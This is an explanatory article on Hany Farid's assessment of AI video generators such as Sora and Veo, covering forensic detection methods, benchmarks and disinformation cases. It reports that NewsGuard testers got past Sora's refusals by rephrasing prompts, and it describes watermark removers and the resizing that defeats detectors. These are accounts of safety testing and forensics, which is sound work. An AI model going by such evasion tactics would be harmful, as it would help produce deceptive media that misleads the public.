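# Hany Farid on Sora, Veo and realistic AI-generated video

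## Farid's first response to Sora in 2024

Text-to-video models are AI systems that generate a whole video clip from a written description. They drew wide public attention on 15 February 2024, when OpenAI presented Sora. Journalists asked outside experts to assess it, including Hany Farid, a computer scientist who helped found digital forensics, the study of whether images, recordings and videos are authentic. Farid has followed these systems since then, as a researcher and as co-founder of a company that sells tools for detecting fakes.

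In The Edge's podcast *Deepfakes with Hany Farid*, a recording of a September 2024 talk, Farid describes how he got into the field. While waiting in a library queue in 1997, he picked up a copy of the US Federal Rules of Evidence and read that courts would treat digital photographs exactly like film. This seemed wrong to him, since digital images are so easy to alter. A few years later, when he was at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, he pasted a friend's face onto a photograph of a tennis star as a joke. He had to enlarge the head to make it fit, and it occurred to him that this must leave a trace that software could measure. He stayed at Dartmouth for 20 years and moved to the University of California, Berkeley, in 2019. He went back to Dartmouth in July 2026. Dartmouth first made his return public in *Hany Farid Awarded McGuire Prize for Digital Forensics Work* (2026).

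Farid's company, GetReal Security, dates from about 2022 and builds detection tools for news organisations, law enforcement and large firms. GetReal Security (2025) announced $17.5 million in new funding, with Farid as chief science officer and a board member. Since June 2023 he has also advised the Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led group that promotes labels recording where a file came from. So he has had a commercial interest in people taking fakes seriously since before he first commented on Sora.

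### How a text-to-video model works

OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) outlines Sora's method but leaves out the details of the model. Training starts with a large collection of videos and detailed captions, which OpenAI trained a separate model to write. Another network compresses each video in time and picture size, and the software cuts the compressed version into blocks that OpenAI calls spacetime patches. Each patch covers a small area of the picture over a short stretch of time. During training, Sora receives the caption and patches with random noise mixed in, and has to predict the clean patches. After enough repetitions, it can turn noise into video that fits a caption.

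Making a new clip uses only the second half of that process. A language model expands the user's short prompt into a long description. The system then lays out a grid of patches of pure noise and removes the noise over many steps, guided by the description. The size of the grid determines the size of the clip. A decoder turns the finished patches back into pixels. A system that works by removing noise is called a diffusion model, and most image generators are also diffusion models.

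The patches extend through time because a video must be coherent from frame to frame. In *This Month in Generative AI*, his column for the Content Authenticity Initiative, Farid (2024) pointed out that a second of video consists of 24 to 30 still images, and that a run of realistic stills does not add up to a coherent video. The systems of a year earlier lacked this coherence, and he recalled their attempts at "Will Smith eating spaghetti" as the stuff of nightmares. Sora works on many frames together, and OpenAI says this is why a person can pass behind something and come out the same person.

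In Scientific American's *Everything to Know About OpenAI's New Text-to-Video Generator, Sora*, Jeong Joon Park of the University of Michigan said that Sora's algorithm was almost identical to existing ones and that OpenAI had simply used more data and a bigger model. Seven months earlier, he had thought photorealistic video from text alone was a long way off.

OpenAI attributes the three-dimensional consistency of Sora's scenes purely to scale. Nobody programmed rules about gravity, lenses or solid objects into the model. In his September talk, Farid said this helps forensic analysts, because a generator that reproduces the statistics of video without explicitly modeling cameras, light or geometry produces physically impossible details that people tend to miss.

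A deepfake is an image, recording or video that someone has made or altered with AI so that it passes for real. In older kinds of video deepfake, software alters real footage by replacing the face (a face-swap) or only the mouth (a lip-sync). The forger needs a suitable recording, and visible flaws where the real and fake parts meet can reveal the forgery. In IT Brew's *What Hany Farid knows about defending against deepfakes*, Farid describes the warping that appears where face-swap software has to hide the movement of the original face. A fully generated clip has no original footage, so it lacks these flaws, and the forger isn't limited to scenes that somebody has filmed.

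### What OpenAI showed, and what was wrong with it

OpenAI released a few dozen sample clips, none longer than 60 seconds. At first it gave access to the model only to some artists and film-makers and to "red teamers" (experts who attack a system to find out how people could misuse it). The public got access in December 2024.

The best-known clip follows a woman in sunglasses down a neon-lit Tokyo street. Scientific American found many errors in it on a second look. The hem of her dress moves too stiffly for cloth. In the close-up, the dress has a new blotchy pattern and her jacket is longer, and in some shots her necklace is gone. In other clips, people and furniture vanish or multiply. Futurism noticed that the woman's left and right legs switch places at about 16 seconds and again at about 31, and wondered whether OpenAI had missed it too. In Science Friday's *OpenAI’s New Product Makes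 Incredibly Realistic Fake Videos* (2024), Rachel Tobac, a hacker who tests companies' defences, described pedestrians in the Tokyo street melting into one another and, in a clip of a cat waking its owner, an arm that turns into a blanket and back.

OpenAI pointed out some of the errors itself, captioning a handful of clips in *Creating video from text* "Weakness." In these clips, wolf pups appear out of nowhere, a basketball hoop explodes, and a plastic chair that archaeologists dig out of the desert fails to behave like a rigid object. Since the company chose which clips to publish, ordinary output was probably worse. Still, most of these faults are easy to see only after somebody points them out, and Tobac doubted that casual viewers would catch them.

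### Farid's reaction

Farid was enthusiastic, telling Scientific American that he saw "really cool applications" for people with ideas and no budget. In his March column, he called the new videos from OpenAI and Google stunning, though not perfect. He made bolder predictions that spring in *Unmasking Deep Fakes* (Pan, Bond and colleagues, 2024), an interview for a Berkeley student journal. He said that anyone would soon be able to make a film at home, and that within a decade the studios pressing for AI might be out of work along with the performers.

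Farid said that if video went the way of still images, its errors would soon become much rarer and much harder to spot. The comparison was fair, because image generators had largely stopped producing hands with too many fingers. Fast motion, at least, took longer to improve than "soon" might suggest. When OpenAI opened Sora to the public ten months later, users who asked for gymnasts got whirling bodies whose limbs morphed into one another, Al-Sibai reported in *Mental Gymnastics*. Videos of slower movement had improved more. By September 2024 Farid was telling his audience that videos of people talking and moving were passing through the uncanny valley, the range in which an artificial human looks almost real but disturbingly off. He considers a medium to be through the valley once people can no longer reliably tell fake from real.

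He also thought that tools like Sora could be "an amplifying factor" for deepfake pornography and political propaganda. These tools don't need source footage, so people can make fakes more quickly and choose from far more scenes.

In his own columns that winter, Farid wrote more about voices. *This Month in Generative AI* (2024), his February column for the Content Authenticity Initiative, describes a speech by Vice President Kamala Harris at Howard University in which someone had replaced the audio so that she seemed to ramble drunkenly. A month later he explained how little material a fake now required. In 2019 researchers had needed eight hours of recordings to clone the voice of the podcaster Joe Rogan, but now one minute of anyone's speech was enough. Researchers at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, had also shown a tool that animates a single photograph to match any soundtrack.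 Farid wrote that the two techniques together can turn one picture into a video of a person saying anything.

Tobac made the same connection with Sora itself. She imagined an AI-generated figure who looks much like a company's vice president, speaks in a cloned voice and orders a bank transfer. She was thinking of a Hong Kong firm that had lost $25.6 million after a video call with a fake finance chief.

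Farid made one firm prediction in his March column, though he said in the same paragraph that he had learned not to make bold ones. He wrote that systems that generate picture and sound together from a single prompt would "soon be here", and gave the example of a couple singing Sinatra on a noisy New York street. He was right, and by October 2025 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) was describing an OpenAI app, also named Sora, whose clips had voices and music.

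### Whether safeguards and detectors could cope

OpenAI had announced several precautions. One filter would reject prompts that asked for extreme violence, sexual content or the likeness of a celebrity, and another would check every frame of the finished video. The company was building a classifier to recognise Sora's output, and it planned to attach content credentials, which record a file's origin in its metadata under an industry standard called C2PA. Farid considered these steps important but insufficient, because every safety feature has a work-around. Siwei Lyu, a specialist in digital forensics at the University at Buffalo, agreed.

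Tobac's examples show how little effort a work-around may take. A prompt for hundreds of people queuing in terrible weather breaks no rule. If someone posts the video on election day and says it shows the local polling station, it may keep voters at home. No prompt filter can catch this, because the lie is in the caption. Credentials would help if the file still carries them and someone checks. In September Farid called them "necessary but not sufficient" and compared them to warning labels on cigarettes. He added that they depend on the cooperation of every company that makes a generator, and he had little hope of getting it from Elon Musk.

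If labels fail, the remaining defence is to analyse the video itself. Lyu and his colleagues ran some existing detection programs on Sora's clips and found that the programs did only slightly better than chance. Scientific American's article doesn't name the programs or give the number of clips, so the result is only a first impression. Even so, it fits poorly with what Farid told Pan and colleagues a few weeks later, that video would be the easiest medium to check for a while because it holds so much data.

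Work published that spring largely reconciles the two. In *Beyond Deepfake Images*, Vahdati, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found that detectors for synthetic images fail on synthetic video because video generators leave substantially different traces, but that detectors trained on those traces identify the videos reliably. For *What Matters in Detecting AI-Generated Videos like Sora?*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to separate real videos from the output of a different generator, Stable Video Diffusion, by appearance, motion and depth. The combined system recognised Sora's clips with high accuracy without having trained on any. Lyu's tools were therefore probably checking for the wrong traces. Farid later ran his own detection experiment.

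The advantage has since shrunk but not disappeared. *SpecSem-Net* (2026) presents a detector that reaches about 96% accuracy on the usual benchmark and 87% on videos from five leading commercial generators, better than any earlier method its developers tried.

Farid told the student journal that AI companies want pictures that look real to people and have no particular reason to defeat his detection algorithms. He said he would be surprised to see, within five years, a fake face so perfect that no computational tool could expose it. The public could still lose the ability to tell real from fake well before laboratories do.

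### Pasquetto's objection

Irene Pasquetto, who studies misinformation at the University of Maryland, questioned the alarm. She told Scientific American that Sora made short videos quicker to produce but posed no new problem. People already had many ways to manipulate video, and a genuine recording with a false caption can start a conspiracy theory. She thought the root causes were social. She also warned that exaggerating the danger makes AI products sound powerful and adds to the hype from which the companies profit.

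Farid accepts much of this. His February column opens with a 2019 video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, in which she seems to slur her words. Someone had only slowed the footage down, and it passed 2.5 million views on Facebook. In his September talk, he cited Stalin, whose retouchers removed officials from photographs after they fell from favor. He called generative AI "jet fuel" for an older problem and said that if he could fix one thing, it would be social media, not AI.

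Farid answers the claim that there is "no new problem" by pointing out that far more people can now make fakes. Faking a photograph once took a darkroom and skill, and now it takes a sentence and a few seconds. The difference is one of degree, but it matters when a lie competes for attention in the first minutes after it appears. He also has a second answer, which I find harder to reconcile with Pasquetto's view.

 

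Once everyone knows that convincing fakes exist, people can dismiss real footage as fake, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. Farid's example is Donald Trump, who apologised in 2016 for his remarks on the *Access Hollywood* tape and, by Farid's account, said a year later that the tape was fake. Real clips with false captions don't create this excuse. But experts who overstate the danger of fakes also make the excuse more plausible, because it works better the more people believe that fakes are everywhere and undetectable.

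Farid had less evidence in 2024 about the size of the harm. The cases he cited that year were a fake photograph of an explosion at the Pentagon, sexual images of Taylor Swift, robocalls in the voice of President Joe Biden and the Hong Kong fraud. All were serious, but none involved a video generated from text. He also made a stronger claim about a Slovak case as the year went on. In the February column he wrote that nobody could say exactly how much a fake recording of one candidate, released 48 hours before the vote, had affected the election. In September he said on stage that the recording had "probably" produced the first impact of a deepfake on an election, and he spoke of an eight-point swing.

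## The traces that AI-generated video leaves

To prove that a clip is fake, an analyst can look for a mark that the generator's maker added on purpose or a flaw that the generator left by accident. In *Human Action CLIPs*, Bohacek and Farid (2024) call methods that rely on deliberate marks "active". These marks include content credentials in the metadata and watermarks hidden in the picture. They are easy to check, but a forger can remove them. A central database of file fingerprints can then match a stripped copy to its lost credentials.

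"Reactive" methods need no such mark. In some, a classifier learns from many real and fake examples which features separate the two. In others, the analyst decides beforehand what to measure, from the statistics of single pixels to the position of a shadow. Farid has worked on such measurements for more than 20 years. According to Longreads' summary of a 2026 profile in *Science*, a fake photograph from the 2004 US presidential election led him to this work. It showed the Democratic candidate John Kerry beside the actress Jane Fonda at a protest against the Vietnam War. The forger had joined two pictures, and Farid reasoned that the light should fall differently on people from different pictures.

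### The shadow test

Shadows give the clearest example of a measured trace. On a sunny day, the tip of a lamp post lies on a straight line between the sun and the tip's shadow on the ground, because the tip blocks the light that would otherwise reach that point. A camera without lens distortion keeps straight lines straight. So a line drawn on the photograph from the shadow through the tip must also pass through the image of the sun, even if the sun is outside the frame.

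The same is true of every other object in the scene, so all the lines must meet at one point. Two lines on a page nearly always cross somewhere, so the analyst needs at least three. If the light is in front of the camera, the lines meet where the light appears in the picture. If it is behind the camera, they meet on the far side of the shadows, below the horizon. If it is directly overhead and the camera is level, the lines are parallel. The test works on uneven ground, but it requires one dominant light. The analyst also has to match each shadow point to the right point on the object, which is much easier at a corner than on a rounded edge.

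The shadow test relies on the geometry of perspective. In *Perspective (In)consistency of Paint by Text*, Farid (2022) examined pictures from DALL-E 2, then OpenAI's text-to-image system, and found that they did not always follow this geometry.

A month later, Farid (2022) examined lighting in *Lighting (In)consistency of Paint by Text*. In a simple model, the brightness of a matte surface under one distant light depends on the angle between the surface and the light, plus a constant for ambient light. Farid used a richer version, in which nine numbers describe light from all directions. He chose pictures of spheres because a sphere's outline reveals which way its surface faces at every pixel, which lets software solve for the nine numbers.

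The lighting in 50 generated pictures of a concrete sphere in a garden was broadly like the lighting in 50 photographs, with an R² of 0.80 (1 would be perfect agreement). Farid then generated ten pictures of several grey spheres each and compared the lighting on five spheres within each picture. Spheres under the same sun should be lit the same way, but the R² was only 0.54 to 0.69. He didn't report the same comparison for photographs, so some of the disagreement may be measurement error. He left open whether larger models would get the lighting right.

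Two years later, generated pictures still contained errors of this kind. Sarkar (2024), in *Shadows Don't Lie*, trained a classifier on objects and their shadows. It picked out a picture in which the sun is behind the camera but the shadows fall to the right. All three experiments used still images. Farid has since checked videos for the same kind of error, including a clip from Iran, but Kupferschmidt (2026), in *Deepfakes are everywhere. The godfather of digital forensics is fighting back*, describes his geometric method as "increasingly tested" by sophisticated fakes.

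Farid values such tests partly because he testifies in court. In Scientific American's *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast*, he says he names the artifact he looked for and shows the jury that he found it, rather than telling them something is fake "because the computer told me so." Anyone in the courtroom can redraw the lines of a shadow test with a ruler. At GetReal, he says, the team looks for traces that occur across many generators and that it can still measure after a file is recompressed and resized.

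### Human Action CLIPs

In Farid's main published experiment on text-to-video models, he and Matyas Bohacek of Stanford University trained a classifier. They had first planned another physical test, in which they would reconstruct people's bodies in three dimensions and look for movements that no real body could make. They gave up that plan because the software could not reliably recover a body across many poses, or when something hid part of it.

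Bohacek and Farid first built DeepAction, a dataset of 3,100 clips from seven video generators, including a pre-release version of Google's Veo. The clips show 100 everyday actions, such as folding laundry or doing a handstand, and last between 2 and 10.7 seconds. For comparison, they took 100 real videos of the same actions from Pexels, a stock footage site. Matching the actions kept the classifier from learning to treat an action, such as dancing, as a sign that a video is fake.

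The classifier first uses CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, to turn each frame into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers that represents the frame's content. Pictures with similar content get similar lists, and so do a picture and a caption that fits it. A standard program called a support vector machine then finds the boundary that best separates the embeddings of real frames from those of fake ones. The classifier labels each frame of a new video as real or fake, and labels the whole video fake if most of its frames are. In one version, it correctly labeled 84.3% of frames and, by using this majority vote, 97.0% of videos.

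The best version, for which Bohacek and Farid had also retrained CLIP on captions that state whether an image is real or fake, got 99.2% of videos right. They also tried a shortcut that measured whether a frame's embedding was closer to a phrase like "authentic image" or to one like "AI-generated image". This reached 96.2% with the retrained CLIP, but between 44% and 64% with the ordinary one. They stress that the shortcut needs no explicit training, which is true only of the last step, because CLIP itself had been retrained.

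To see whether the simpler classifier, with ordinary CLIP embeddings, would work on new generators, Bohacek and Farid trained it on six generators at a time and tested it on the one they had left out. It scored 95.9% on Veo and 95.2% on average. They contrast this with the method of Vahdati and colleagues, whose detectors rely on low-level traces. That method's score, which uses a different measure of accuracy, fell from about 99 to between 67 and 77 when one generator was missing from the training data.

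The classifier also flagged 97.1% of 100 clips without people, made by Sora and Runway, although it had never trained on Sora. Bohacek and Farid conclude that it had learned something about AI-generated content in general. But the test contained no real videos, so a classifier that tends to label videos fake would also do well on it. This one showed that tendency on unfamiliar webcam recordings, half of which were face-swap or lip-sync deepfakes. It recognised 93.1% of the fakes but only 15.2% of the real videos, and they report an overall accuracy of 55.8%. On footage from a computer game, where "fake" was the right answer, its accuracy was 39.1%.

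Bohacek and Farid also tested laundering, which means resizing, compressing or re-encoding a file in a way that weakens forensic traces. The simpler classifier was 96.9% accurate before laundering. Its accuracy was 93.8% at half the original resolution, 72.8% at a quarter and 51.0% at a tenth, which is no better than chance. Compression reduced accuracy much less, to 92.3% at a tenth of the original bit rate. So the classifier should still work on an ordinary re-upload but not on a tiny, blurry copy. The drop at low resolution also casts some doubt on the idea that the classifier works by meaning alone, because a person can usually still tell what is happening in a small picture. Bohacek and Farid accept that some fine detail must matter.

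The researchers say they don't fully understand what the classifier responds to. One guess is that video generators leave a trace because they use similar embeddings to turn prompts into pictures. Farid could hardly explain the classifier's results to a jury the way he explains a shadow.

Bohacek did the work during an internship at Google, and YouTube, which Google owns, supported it with a gift. Google also made three of the seven generators. Bohacek and Farid released the dataset but kept the code private to avoid helping forgers, which makes the exact results harder for others to check.

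### What a small error rate does

The best classifier recognised 99.9% of the fakes and 98.5% of the real videos. The practical value of these figures depends on how common fakes are. The following arithmetic is not in the paper. If 1% of 10,000 videos are fake, the classifier catches practically all of the 100 fakes, but it also wrongly flags 1.5% of the 9,900 real videos, or about 149. About three in five of the flagged videos are then real. If half of the 10,000 videos are fake, it catches about 4,995 of them and wrongly flags 75 real ones, so more than 98% of the flagged videos are fake.

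In CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026), Farid estimates that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake, which would favour the second case. A tool that monitors a company's video calls is much closer to the first. Farid told Scientific American that keeping false positives very low is the hardest part of the job. If the software keeps flagging real colleagues as fake, people will ignore it as they ignore car alarms.

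The 98.5% is also the less reliable of the two figures. It is based on 100 stock videos, and Bohacek and Farid held back only a fifth of the data for testing in each run. Shaky phone footage or security camera recordings could produce many more false alarms, as the webcam videos did.

### Traces in the pixels

Bohacek and Farid chose embeddings because laundering tends to destroy low-level traces, the faint regularities that a generator leaves in the pixels. Farid still uses such traces to check photographs. In his TED talk *How To Spot Fake AI Photos* (2025), he removes the visible content of a picture so that only noise remains, then computes the Fourier transform, which shows how strong each repeating pattern in the noise is. A generated picture produces a star-like pattern that a natural photograph lacks. He adds that no forensic technique is perfect and goes on to a second test, which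 checks whether lines that are parallel in the world, like railway tracks, converge on a single point in the picture.

In *Seeing What Matters* (2025), Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues found similar bright spots in the output of every video generator they examined. The spots arise at the last step of generation, when the decoder enlarges the compressed video and leaves a faint regular pattern. Ordinary video compression removes most of the spots, but those along the diagonal survive. Compression also adds spots along the horizontal and vertical directions, even in real videos, so a detector that relies on those directions can easily go wrong.

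Corvi and colleagues therefore trained a detector to focus on the diagonal part of the signal. They ran real videos through the part of a generator that compresses and enlarges them, which added the pattern without visibly changing the videos. In other training clips, they replaced parts of the fake signal with the real one but left the diagonal part unchanged. They trained the detector on the output of only one generator, and it averaged 94.3% on 15 others, including 98.5% on the first Sora.

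Corvi and colleagues also tried a simple classifier on ordinary CLIP embeddings, much like Bohacek and Farid's. It reached 71.2% on four newer generators, while their own method reached 91.8%. Part of the gap comes from a badly placed cut-off between real and fake. When they measured only how well each method ranks fakes above real videos, the CLIP classifier scored 90.7 out of 100 and their method scored 98.7. The CLIP classifier had also been trained on a single generator instead of six. Still, the result suggests that Bohacek and Farid's figures depended on the variety of their training data.

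The two groups disagree about which traces will last. Corvi and colleagues expect visible errors to disappear as generators improve, while the pattern in the pixels comes from how generators are built. They concede that they might have to retrain their detector or adapt the method for a generator built on different principles.

### Sora 2 and later models

The generators in DeepAction are now out of date, and Farid's group seems to have published no video detector since. Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (July 2026) reported him as saying that fakes were evading tools he had created. Other groups have tested detectors on the newer models, with very uneven results.

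*MPF-Net* (2026) agrees with Corvi and colleagues. It argues that models such as Veo have largely eliminated large visible errors and that reasoning about a video's content is becoming obsolete. But some of the best recent results come from systems that reason about content. For *Skyra*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2025) had people mark the visible errors in thousands of AI-generated videos, such as objects that vanish or limbs that move unnaturally, and trained a language model that can view video to find more. The model names each error and marks when and where in the frame it occurs. It scored 91.0% on Sora 2. Older detectors scored between 50% and 64% in the same test, similar to what Lyu found with the first Sora, and general chatbots did no better than chance.

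A high detection rate can be misleading if a detector also labels real videos as fake. *Physics-Driven Spatiotemporal Modeling for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2025) presents one of the older detectors, which uses a conservation law from physics to describe how real videos change over time. In Li and colleagues' test, it caught 98.7% of the fakes, but its overall accuracy was 49.7% because it also labelled nearly every real video as fake. Skyra had the same tendency during training. One error is enough to prove that a video is fake, but concluding that it is real requires a complete search. Li and colleagues countered this tendency by penalising false positives more heavily than missed fakes.

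Compression cut Skyra's average accuracy from 91.0% to 80.8%. The system caught as many fakes as before, but the figures imply that the share of real videos it wrongly flagged rose from about 6% to 27%. Li and colleagues also warn that Skyra's explanations may be overconfident or partly made up. A language model's written explanation is easier to follow than a bare score, but it isn't a measurement that an expert can repeat in court.

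A year later, Du, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WeVisForensics*, tested Skyra on a different collection of Sora 2 clips, and its accuracy fell to 50.6%. The best earlier detector they tried got 67.6%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general model that Google has since replaced, got 48.6%. Their own system reached 82.4%. It uses one model to decide what to check and call on up to four specialist checks, which cover things like physical consistency, on-screen text and sound. In one clip, a woman points at some product boxes. The first check found her skin suspiciously smooth, which make-up or a filter could explain. The second found the same malformed letter A on several labels, and the system concluded that the clip was fake.

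Du and colleagues also report 97.0% to 98.8% on their own benchmark, which includes Sora 2 and Veo 3.1. They give no separate score for either model, and they included a generated clip only after reviewers confirmed that it contained an error of the relevant kind. Skyra also did much better on this benchmark, with about 83% on visual and physical errors. The way the clips were selected probably explains much of the contrast with the other Sora 2 clips, and it partly supports *MPF-Net*. Systems that look for visible errors work very well on clips that contain them, but some of the newest clips may not contain any.

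Du and colleagues' system correctly identified every real video but missed about a quarter of the fakes when tested on generators that were not in its training data. For Farid's purposes, missing some fakes is better than mislabelling real videos, because false alarms would make a positive result weaker evidence that a video is fake. However, a video that passes the test may still be fake.

*A Generalizable and Explainable Framework for Synthetic Video Detection* (2026) describes a way to detect generated video using only the first digits of numbers computed from it. Under Benford's law, the first digit in many natural collections of numbers is 1 far more often than 9. The numbers computed from video don't follow this law, but their first digits still differ enough between real and generated videos for a small classifier to tell them apart with more than 90% accuracy.

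Farid expects detectors to become reliable for live calls before they do for files. A forger on a call has to produce the fake in real time, and detection software can analyse hundreds of frames over five seconds before giving a result. Someone forging a file, such as a Veo or Sora clip, can work all day and publish only the best result. Farid told Scientific American that GetReal's product analyses calls "with very high fidelity", but he gave no error rates.

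## Veo 3 and Sora 2 in 2025

Google announced Veo 3 on 20 May 2025, and its main advance was sound. TechRadar pointed out in *Google's Veo 3 marks the end of AI video's 'silent era'* (2025) that earlier generators, including the first Sora, could not produce audio together with the picture. Fortin, Martins and Odoom of Google explained in *Build with Veo 3, now available in the Gemini API* (2025) that the model creates dialogue, effects and music in the same pass as the video and keeps them synchronised. They gave developers a price of $0.75 per second, so a typical eight-second clip of somebody talking cost $6.

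Veo 3 came 14 months after Farid predicted such a system. In WBUR's *Can we even trust videos anymore?*, a radio interview from December 2025, he said the breakthrough of Veo 3 and Sora 2 was that they generate a "space time volume", frame after frame, with an audio stream. Only the sound was new, but it meant forgers no longer needed separate tools for the voice and the picture. A person in a Veo 3 clip can also state a false claim aloud, so the clip can mislead without the false caption that a silent video of a ruined street would need.

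### Fake footage of the war between Israel and Iran

Israel and Iran went to war within a month of the announcement, and fake footage spread at once. The three most viewed fakes that BBC fact-checkers found had more than 100 million views combined, according to *Israel-Iran conflict unleashes wave of AI disinformation*.

Chopra, Itthipongmaetee and Nass (2025) reported in *Tech-fueled misinformation distorts Iran-Israel fighting* that Farid's company, GetReal, linked several clips of wrecked Israeli aircraft and buildings, and of Iranian missiles on a trailer, to Veo 3. The article doesn't describe GetReal's method, but there is other evidence that people used Veo 3 to fake footage of the war. The Tehran Times posted a video, with the Veo watermark still visible, of a missile supposedly hitting Tel Aviv. Abrar, writing for the fact-checking site Dismislab, traced three more war videos to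 the model. In one, a man in uniform stands in front of rubble, begs Iran to stop and says that half of Israel is gone. Many users thought the video was real, even though he is holding a boom microphone.

Farid was more tentative about the best-known clip from Iran. On 23 June Israel struck Evin Prison in Tehran, and within minutes an account on X posted what looked like grainy black-and-white security footage of an explosion at the entrance. Experts told CBS News that the sign above the door was wrong and the explosion had inconsistencies. In CBS News' *AI-generated videos are fueling falsehoods about Iran-Israel conflict, researchers say*, Farid said he believed the video might have come from an image-to-video tool, which animates a still picture. He did not name a model. Google was still promising image-to-video for Veo 3 in July, so the clip may well have come from another system. Such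 a tool would let a forger start from a genuine photograph, so the buildings in the background would match the real place.

Darren Linvill of Clemson University told CBS News that older technology could have produced a related fake, of a reporter outside the prison, and that newer tools only made such fakes cheaper, faster to produce and possible at greater scale. Pasquetto had said much the same of the first Sora. But speed matters a good deal when a fake appears within minutes of an air strike, before real footage of the damage is available for comparison.

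Farid also gave the public a practical clue, which was a video's length. Veo 3 videos were normally eight seconds long or made of several clips of about that length. He told Chopra and colleagues that this "obviously doesn't prove a video is fake" but should make people stop and check before they share it. The clue is no stronger than that, because plenty of real clips are short and a forger can trim a fake to any length.

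The advice also became outdated quickly. When Sora 2 came out that autumn, it made clips of up to ten seconds. According to OpenAI's *Video generation with Sora*, the developer version later made 20-second clips, which users could extend to two minutes. Farid had told The New York Times in October that any advice on spotting AI-generated video would be short-lived. The Star reprinted the article as *AI video generators are now so good*.

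### Sora 2 and its app

OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, with a phone app that worked much like TikTok. Users typed a prompt, got a short clip with sound and could post it to a feed or download it. The app was open only to invited users in the United States and Canada, but reached a million downloads in five days.

The Sora app's most unusual feature was the "cameo". Users recorded themselves and then decided whether friends, everyone or nobody else could put them into videos. Axios reported in *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) that the app notified people when someone used their cameo and let them delete the result. OpenAI was supposed to block other depictions of real people, but The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that users were posting clips that got past this protection within the first 24 hours.

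Consent did not prevent misuse even where the controls worked. Katie Notopoulos, a Business Insider correspondent, opened her cameo to everyone as an experiment. She told WBUR that strangers had made around a hundred videos with her face, and that many were fetish content that did not break the ban on nudity. Farid agreed with her advice against opening a cameo to everyone. He added that the setting matters less than it seems, because apps from less scrupulous developers need only one photograph and a few seconds of a person's voice.

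OpenAI at first allowed videos of dead people, who could not consent to them. Users made so many of Martin Luther King Jr. that on 16 October the company announced an agreement with his family to prevent "disrespectful depictions", as Fortune (2025) reported.

### The expected harms and the first evidence

Three days after the launch, The New York Times published Hsu and colleagues' *OpenAI's Sora Makes Disinformation Extremely Easy and Extremely Real* (2025). Hsu and colleagues attributed to "experts" in general the warning that realistic videos could worsen conflicts, defraud consumers, swing elections or frame people for crimes. Other outlets have since credited this list of likely harms to Farid, and Tech Digest prints it as a direct quotation from him. Farid himself spoke more broadly and vaguely, saying he worried for democracy, the economy and institutions.

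Two weeks later NewsGuard, a company that tracks disinformation, tested how readily Sora would produce videos of false claims. Its analysts typed 20 claims that had recently spread online into the app, each as a plain statement, and rephrased the prompt up to twice if Sora refused (Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2025, *OpenAI’s Sora*). They got videos for 16 of the claims, 11 of them at the first attempt and typically in under five minutes. One video showed a Moldovan election official destroying pro-Russian ballots, and another showed a toddler in the custody of US immigration officers. The 16 included all five claims that came from Russian influence operations.

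The sample is small, and the analysts left out six claims about named public officials because OpenAI said it would block such videos. Including them would probably have lowered the rate. NewsGuard didn't show the videos to viewers, so "convincing" is its own judgement, and it noticed mismatched lip movements and abrupt cuts. The same article has better evidence that such clips deceive people. Three Sora videos of police pepper-spraying supposed Antifa protesters had already drawn millions of views, and many users seemed to believe them even though the Sora logo was still there.

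The food-stamp videos spread later that October, while a government shutdown was disrupting the US food aid programme, SNAP. In one TikTok video, an AI-generated woman tells an AI-generated television reporter that she sells her food stamps for cash, which would be a crime. The New York Times analysed more than 3,000 comments, using AI tools to help sort them, and found that nearly two-thirds treated the interview as real. Hundreds vilified the woman, some in racist terms. Fox News reported on a similar fake as if it were genuine and later removed the article. These details come from The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025), a reprint of the Times report.

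Farid told WBUR that such videos don't have to be very good, because they match a story people already want to believe. He blamed a "perfect storm" of AI, social media and political polarization.

The comments fit this explanation but don't prove it. People who comment are not typical viewers, some of the accounts may have been fake, and the video was also fairly realistic, so nobody can tell how much of the effect came from prejudice rather than realism. A case from India in the same report is stronger evidence, because the video hardly needed better realism to spread. The TikTok video appeared to show a man cooking biryani with gutter water. It carried the Sora watermark and its creator said it was made with AI, but accounts on X and Facebook spread it as real, amid a wave of AI videos that denigrated Muslims.

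### The safeguards

OpenAI declined to take part in the WBUR programme but sent a statement citing visible moving watermarks and C2PA metadata on downloaded videos, internal systems for recognising its own output, and policies against deceptive use. Farid joked that ChatGPT must have written it, since he had been hearing the same response from Silicon Valley for 20 years. In his more detailed answer, he said OpenAI had done a few things, but not enough, and was neither the best nor the worst company in the field.

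Sora 2's visible watermark failed first, with services that removed it appearing within hours. Farid called this "predictable" in 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web*, since the same had happened with earlier models. 404 Media tried three of these services, and all of them removed the watermark in seconds. Neither Farid nor Rachel Tobac, who had also assessed the first Sora, thought companies should stop using watermarks.

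NewsGuard's next test, described in *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026), supports them. Chomnalez and Marchl asked chatbots about 20 Sora videos with and without the Sora watermark. ChatGPT failed to identify the videos as AI-generated in 92.5% of its answers when the watermark was missing, but in only 7.5% when it was present. Grok did worse, and once mistook the watermark for the logo of a broadcaster called "Sora News". A watermark therefore helps those who know what it means, provided nobody has removed it.

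Farid said on WBUR that Sora's free app added a watermark, but that customers who paid to use the model through its programming interface (API), which lets developers build it into their own software, got videos without one. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) confirmed this, reporting that the developer version added neither the watermark nor content credentials. It also reported that subscribers to the "pro" plan could download some videos unmarked.

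OpenAI's documents disagree about which Sora 2 videos carried a visible watermark. In *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), the company wrote that "all outputs carry a visible watermark" at launch. But its *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), published the same day, promised the mark only for videos downloaded from the website or the app. The API had other restrictions, and OpenAI's later guide for developers lists bans on real people and on uploaded pictures of human faces. Under these bans, a developer could not simply request an unmarked video of a politician, but could request one of an invented woman selling food stamps.

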